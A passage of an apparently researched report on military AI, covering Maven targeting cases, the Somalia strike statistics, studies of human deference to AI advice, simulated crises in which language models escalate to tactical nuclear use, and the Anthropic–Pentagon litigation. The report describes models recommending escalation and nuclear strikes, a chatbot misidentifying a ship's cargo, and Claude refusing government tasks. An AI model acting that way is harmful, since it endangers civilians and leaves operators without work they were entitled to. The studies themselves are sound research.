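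Maven now does roughly what some staff thought it did in February. This should help, but Maven still can't correct the official databases. If an analyst confirms in Maven that a barracks has become a clinic and nobody updates the database, the correction could sit unread in one system, as the 2019 note did. Flags are also of little use if officers can dismiss them under pressure. A rule that blocks a strike until a named person has looked at a recent image would be harder to bypass than another on-screen warning.

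### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, AI introduced the mistake and people caught it. In the spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning its response (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship but stood down after officials found that an analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

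CNN based the story on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Officials checked whether the report was false, but the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying.

Officials found the error in time, but that doesn't show they would catch a mistake about one building on a list of a thousand. A plan to board a Chinese ship gets much more attention from senior people, who have good reason to ask where the intelligence came from. The mistakes that come to light are also likely to be the dramatic ones. If a chatbot misidentified a warehouse and a missile then destroyed it, there might be nobody left who both knew about the mistake and had a reason to complain.

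### The car in Barisha

The clearest published case of AI detection leading to civilian deaths dates from October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was driving home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's computer vision detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

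Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, in a book by Katrina Manson. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake was treating it as a threat, which more accurate detection wouldn't have prevented. The same alert might have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying fighters, but an alert in the middle of a raid also puts pressure on a commander to act. AI's contribution is easier to identify here than in Minab. Without the alert, the men would probably have driven on, although someone might have noticed them a minute later.

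### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. Shabibi tried to find out for Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the armed group Al Shabaab and others for more than a decade. His study for Airwars compares the two years before Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017 with the two years after. It counts alleged American strikes, including some the United States may not have confirmed, and its death counts are minimums.

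| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times as many |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, or 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 added deaths.

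The main reason not to blame Maven for either part is that the rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which freed commanders from some of the Obama administration's limits on strikes. Looser rules would likely lead to more strikes and riskier ones, even without AI. The "before" period also covers both sets of rules, because its last nine months came after the change.

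Chance could also explain the higher rate. If every death were an independent event, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates would run from about 0.8 to 2.1, which is consistent with anything from a fall of a sixth to a doubling. But one missile can kill a whole family, so the deaths aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Two or three strikes could account for all 19 extra deaths. Better reporting from Somali villages would also raise the count, even if the strikes were no deadlier.

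It's also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. Its developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, but labels on a camera feed may not have affected most decisions. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. If so, Maven may have been used where commanders were already taking more risks.

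None of this rules out Maven as a cause of civilian harm. If it found more things to attack, it helped cause the increase in strikes, and the number of deaths per strike would not show that effect. To separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, researchers would need the military's own log showing each strike's date, the rules in force, whether Maven was running on the video feed, and whether one of its detections started the process. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. The nine months between March and December 2017 would be especially useful, because the new rules were in force and Maven had not yet arrived. If deaths per strike had already jumped during those months, the rules would be the more likely cause.

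Somalia alone may have had too few strikes for this. A study would need more than 400 strikes in each group to reliably detect a rise from 0.39 to 0.52, and more still because deaths come in clusters. The Iran campaign, with over 13,000 targets, would be large enough. Maven was probably in use throughout, but researchers could compare targets first detected by Maven with targets from the old lists.

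### The claim that AI reduces civilian harm

Supporters of military AI say that it protects civilians by making strikes more accurate. The Israeli military has said this about the Gospel without releasing supporting data. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or improved accuracy in Somalia. This does not show that Maven failed to do so, because the change of rules could have hidden a real improvement or made it look as if Maven had made things worse.

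The best argument on the other side is Albergotti's, that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab because it can take in far more information than people can, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder hope that automatic checks against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. These are arguments about what software could do, not measurements, and a school is easy to find once people know where to look. A fair test would run the check on a whole target list and count false alarms as well as errors caught.

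Even a mediocre checker could pass that test. Suppose a list of 13,000 targets includes 20 that are really schools or clinics, and the software catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 18 of the schools and clinics, along with 649 other targets. At an hour each, 25 analysts could review all 667 in less than four working days. These error rates are invented, but the result holds even if they are several times worse. This use of AI is also safer than most, because a false alarm takes up an hour of an analyst's time and doesn't kill anyone.

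Albergotti also compares military AI to driverless cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, although single crashes get more attention. Armed forces don't publish anything like crashes per mile, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Automation also increases the number of strikes, as he acknowledges. A driverless taxi mostly replaces a journey that someone would have made anyway, but faster targeting can lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have carried out. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. In Somalia, where strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total the same.

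## Experiments on human operators and on language models

Real operations seldom show how well people check an AI's recommendations. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give participants wrong advice and count how often they accept it.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. In each of these, they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer.

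The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst and whether it was correct. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing.

Participants with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after its advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a little knowledge making people overconfident, while more knowledge teaches them the technology's limits. That is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Few participants were in the most knowledgeable and experienced group, and the factors in the main analysis explained only about 2 per cent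 of the variation in who changed their answers.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the picture was enough to find the right answer.

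| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, when the AI's advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
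| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Cadets accepted wrong advice from the AI less than half as often as the public did. But about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice still changed a cadet's answer from right to wrong, on a task where the right answer was visible. That rate excludes cases where a cadet had already made the same mistake and the AI confirmed it.

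People can also reject good advice, as the crew of the USS Vincennes reportedly did with the Aegis system in 1988 before shooting down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the experiment that cadets were no better than the public at avoiding this error, but the 44 per cent figure probably reflects many cadets who already had the right answer and kept it, rather than distrust of the AI. The researchers defined following advice as changing an answer to match it, so a cadet who agreed with the AI from the start could have counted as rejecting it. About half of the AI's advice was correct, which would be roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. The researchers recorded 229 rejections, so the cadets would have rejected correct advice almost 90 per cent of the time, which seems too high to be explained by distrust.

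It's also unclear why the cadets resisted bad advice better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Knowledge of AI had no measurable effect once they allowed for the other differences. Skill at the task may matter more. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, so they had little to lose by deferring to someone else. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

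The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for the other adviser, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. It is encouraging that the cadets took testing into account, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing, and in a real command that claim would come from the supplier or the office that bought the system.

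Checking real targets is harder than the experiment's task in several ways. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate, whereas the experiment's adviser was wrong half the time, so participants had plenty of reminders to check. The time limits were close to the 20-second checks that one Israeli officer described, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such rapid decisions were probably wrong. But nobody can tell from a picture whether a man belongs to Hamas. The experiment's harder rounds, which completely hid one of the identifying features, are a closer match, because people checking a target against an outdated database, as before the Minab strike, may also lack the one fact they need. The researchers excluded these rounds from the error counts because participants couldn't verify the answers, so the results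 describe the easiest kind of check.

### Tests of Maven's object recognition

Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to search video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. In later tests, made public in 2024, Maven got about 60 per cent of its identifications right, compared with 84 per cent for the 18th Airborne Corps' human analysts.

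The images and the objects may have been very different in the two tests, so the software didn't necessarily get worse. Neither figure gives the number of false alarms. The software may still be worth using even though the analysts scored better, because a program that finds 60 per cent of the vehicles in footage that nobody would otherwise have watched is useful to an army.

The 60 per cent figure is old, and the models used against Iran may be far better, but there seems to be no newer public score. Katrina Manson described several more recent cases in a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank (Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms weren't adapted to snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered new satellite images and had the software retrained overnight. In 2025 developers showed General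 Caine that algorithms intended for drones could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which is in charge of Maven's computer vision, credits it with "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

Manson also reported that planners would accept less precise algorithms in a war at sea if civilian ships had been given time to leave the area. This makes sense because the proportion of real targets among the objects scanned matters as much as the quality of the software.

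### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. These rates are invented. In each row of the table, the detector scans 10,000 objects, and only the number of real targets among them changes.

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are real targets | Overall accuracy |
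|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% | 95% |

The first row might represent a convoy of military vehicles on a closed road, and the third a city where one vehicle in a hundred belongs to an armed group. In the city, more than five out of six alerts are wrong. Overall accuracy is still slightly higher than on the road, because every ordinary car that the software correctly ignores counts as a correct result. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy for a detector even if most of its alerts were wrong.

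Finding more of the targets would make the detector's alerts only slightly more reliable. If it found 99 per cent of targets, only 17 per cent of its alerts in the city would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent instead would raise that share to 65 per cent.

A person who checks the alerts removes many of the errors, but not all. If reviewers accepted false alarms as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, they would approve 41 of the 495. Even if they also approved all 90 real targets, nearly a third of the approved list would be wrong. At the general public's rate, they would approve 90 false alarms, as many as the real targets. Checking vehicles in a city is a different task from identifying aircraft, so the true rates could be much better or worse. A second reviewer would reduce the 41 mistakes to three or four if the two erred independently, but two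 people looking at the same blurred image probably wouldn't.

More alerts also leave less time for each one. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson said that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly declining.

### Language models and the decision to use force

Researchers have also tested what language models recommend in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. The starting situation varied and could include an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common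 than escalation and that nuclear strikes were rare. Those models are now several generations old, and no human adviser or commander could change their choices before they took effect. The study still matters because it found that escalation came suddenly and without a reliable pattern, which makes it hard to design safeguards.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler design to test what makes a model more likely to recommend war. He wrote five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war and a humanitarian intervention, and varied seven facts in each. Each fact had two versions, such as a high or low chance of victory, giving 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. He gave each combination to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

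The 64,000 answers averaged about 35. Strong support at home raised the score by 26 points and a good chance of victory by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9 points, heavy military losses by 8, economic damage by 7 and civilian deaths by 6. Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths mattered least of the four costs.

That ranking depends on the numbers he chose. The "low" version of civilian deaths was up to 5,000 in the first month and the "high" version was at least 10,000, so the model may have been comparing one very high toll with another twice as high. For military deaths, the versions were up to 1,000 and at least 10,000, a tenfold difference that would be expected to have a bigger effect. Measuring how much weight the model gives to civilian lives would require a version in which hardly any civilians die.

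Chupilkin then gave one scenario to four other models and called the results "remarkably consistent", but they differed in some respects. Average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a better chance of victory made Sonnet less willing to invade. An army that swapped one of these models for another could have received very different advice from the same briefing. All five models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that armed forces use today.

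### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Payne varied the opponents and the crisis, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

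At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them. Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. It used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them.

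The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. Each turn, territory went to whichever side had escalated further, and a large enough lead ended the game. Players that made concessions were therefore likely to lose territory, so a model trying to win had good reason to avoid them. Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars also came from a rule that randomly made some nuclear moves more extreme than the player had chosen, while Gemini chose the third deliberately. Still, the rules didn't force players to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

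*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use when eight models answered single multiple-choice questions instead of playing a game. The researchers collected about 380,000 answers to prompts based on 151 scenarios. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising. In the escalation scenarios, they sometimes added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option.

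In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and an actual strike in less than 2 per cent. On average, they chose one of the nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. The added sentences raised the rate significantly for only three models, by up to eight percentage points. The developer's home country was a poor guide to the results, since the two models that chose nuclear options most often and the one that chose them least were all Chinese.

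The rate below 2 per cent and the rate of 95 per cent are compatible because the first counts answers and the second counts whole games. A small chance of nuclear use at each decision can add up to a large one over a long crisis. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. At 10 per cent per decision, 96 per cent would.

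Neither experiment included human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. The multiple-choice format also restricts the advice models can give. When the researchers repeated some of the escalation questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, often to combine the listed actions or attach conditions to them. Wording can also affect the advice. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models tested in a simulated dispute over Greenland became more escalatory when the scenario was framed around coercion.

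Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is more likely to affect such a decision by helping to write the assessment or list of options that a leader reads. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that the next run might contradict it. Asking several times would expose the inconsistency, but consistent answers can still be bad. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios, also chose nuclear strikes most often.

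## Court records of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Private emails, an internal memorandum and sworn statements became public through the lawsuits, so this dispute is much better documented than anything Claude did in Iran.

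The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued it in San Francisco on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial and described most of the facts as undisputed. In such a ruling, "undisputed" usually means the other side offered no good evidence against a fact, not that anyone tested it in cross-examination.

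### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company also received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a particular use.

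In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its prohibitions on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could remove the objection about weapons, but it would make the gap in surveillance law worse.

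On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such terms, the only limits on use are those in law and regulation, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons, for example, allows weapons that select and attack targets themselves, as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A later secretary could loosen that directive without asking any supplier.

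Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

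Lin found these threats inconsistent because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. An army can depend on a product whose maker it distrusts, so the threats are not strictly incompatible. But that would be a reason to control the product more tightly, not to stop everyone from doing business with the company.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He also said military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. In the private talks, he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

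### The ban and the designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day.

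The justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum on the risk written on Monday 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates this order to 5 March, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court's opinion dates it to 6 March.

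Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests and approves each new version. The government later focused on a narrower risk, that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

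That risk is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect a large language model, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The government's remaining argument was that officials did not trust Anthropic.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, known as Section 3252, lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military information systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company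 excluded under the 2018 Act can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, directly. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the designations in two courts.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The table compares Lin's reasoning with theirs, as reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

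| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract | Yes. The Pentagon had "ample support" for its view |
| Claude's refusals of government tasks | The Centers for Disease Control had used the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once |
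| Anthropic's questions about a military operation | An executive asked about Claude's use, but Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection | A dispute arose over whether the contract allowed the use |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Chance to respond | None before the government acted | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

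Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is a reasonable fear about how Anthropic trains Claude, but it has little to do with the two contract terms. The terms cannot make a model stop working, and removing them would not prevent it from refusing a task, so the Pentagon would have to test for refusals either way.

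Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not meet the 2018 Act's definition of a risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that the company did meet it, but that was the majority's position, so a "not" is probably missing.)

Some of the disagreement between the courts comes from the wording of the laws. The phrase "any person" gives the Pentagon more room than "adversary" does. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words describe different threats. The technology industry group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more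 uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

Lin also blocked two much broader measures, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order. Its lawyers had earlier told her that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, though Hegseth had announced the opposite.

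She also found procedural failures. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters to Congress did not mention any. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

### Retaliation or a contract dispute

The two courts disagree about Hegseth's motive. The different laws can't explain this, because he made both designations at the same time, after the same quarrel. The sequence of events partly supports the D.C. Circuit majority. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. But by then Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons and surveillance, and newspapers were covering the dispute.

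Lin's best evidence is what officials wrote. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had increased when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The government also kept working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which would be strange if officials suspected the company of sabotage. The National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Mythos in April.

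Anthropic's refusal probably started the dispute, and its public criticism probably made the punishment harsher. If the Pentagon had been concerned only about the contract term, it could have ended the agreement and told contractors to keep Claude out of military systems, without interfering in their civilian business. That interference is the strongest evidence of retaliation, but the appeals court did not have to weigh it.

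The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. In August, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit decided a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". It held that the government must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and hear the company before applying such a label. Anthropic first saw the reasons for its designation on 19 March, two weeks after the designation took effect. A real emergency can justify acting first, but Michael's email about being close to a deal makes an emergency hard to believe.

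On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak support for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to take the case. Unless they do, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, even though Lin struck down the wider bans.

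### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had ever raised the same concerns. Axios reported that month that xAI had just agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the government banned Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said it had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it would enforce these by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its own safety software and involving staff with security clearances. Amodei, whose company had just lost the work that OpenAI won, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information.

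As written, OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. The contract language OpenAI published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the limit would relax too, whereas Anthropic's prohibition would have stayed the same. OpenAI's arrangement could be stronger in practice, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, but this depends on whether safety software can recognise a forbidden use. A request to sort images of vehicles may look the same whether an analyst or a weapon will act on the answer.

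Google's terms, as The Information reported them in April, allow its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. They state that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but they give Google no veto over lawful military decisions. An official who ignored the stated intent might be embarrassed, but Google would have little power to stop them.

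The companies' positions don't necessarily reflect what their staff think. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Who should set the limits

The government begins by arguing that a president is more accountable than the chief executive of a software company, because voters can remove the president but not the executive, and a president who orders an unlawful attack answers to courts and Congress. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, adds that a supplier's power to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it can endanger an operation even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

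Michael said, for example, that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Armed forces that use several models would also have to remember what each company forbids.

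The best argument for the supplier is that its engineers know how the product fails. A manufacturer that thinks its aircraft will crash in certain weather should say so, and should not have to sell it for flying in that weather. Declining to sell also does not veto a military operation if the buyer can go elsewhere. Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, but objected to punishing one for its opinions. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. If an honest warning can cost a company that much, others may keep quiet about their products' faults, and soldiers who already tend to trust machines too much would lose one of their few sources of contrary advice.

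These arguments are compatible when the Pentagon has other suppliers, because Anthropic can insist on its conditions and the Pentagon can reject them and buy elsewhere. In February, however, Claude was the only language model on the military's classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal to sell without conditions gave the company leverage just before a war. By June the military had four models on its secret and top-secret networks, and a single company's refusal mattered much less.

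Having more suppliers weakens the government's complaint about a corporate veto, but it also makes one supplier's refusal a poor safeguard. If one company refuses and three accept, the military can still do the same things with another company's model. The court records show that the Pentagon insisted on being free to decide whether to use Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, but not that it planned to do either. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. But Congress, which is also elected, could ban either use by law, and the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought.

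## What states' rules, votes and disclosures show about trust

The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon act on its distrust of a supplier. Other countries have to judge how far to trust the governments that use AI in war. They can look at whether a state discloses what it does, whether it investigates its failures and publishes the results, which rules it accepts for itself, and whether it supports limits that apply to all states.

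| | Discloses its use of AI | Investigates and publishes failures | Binds itself by rules | Supports international limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Names systems and totals, but no error rates | Investigates, but withheld its Minab report | Public directive on autonomous weapons, with waivers | Voted for UN texts until 2024, against in 2025 |
| Israel | Confirms some systems, disputes accounts of others | Has published some inquiries, but no error rate for Lavender | Describes its procedures in general terms | Abstained, then opposed |
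| Ukraine | Publishes a lot, mostly successes | Counts hits, not false alarms or civilian harm | Officials say that a person decides | Abstained in 2024, but not in 2025 |
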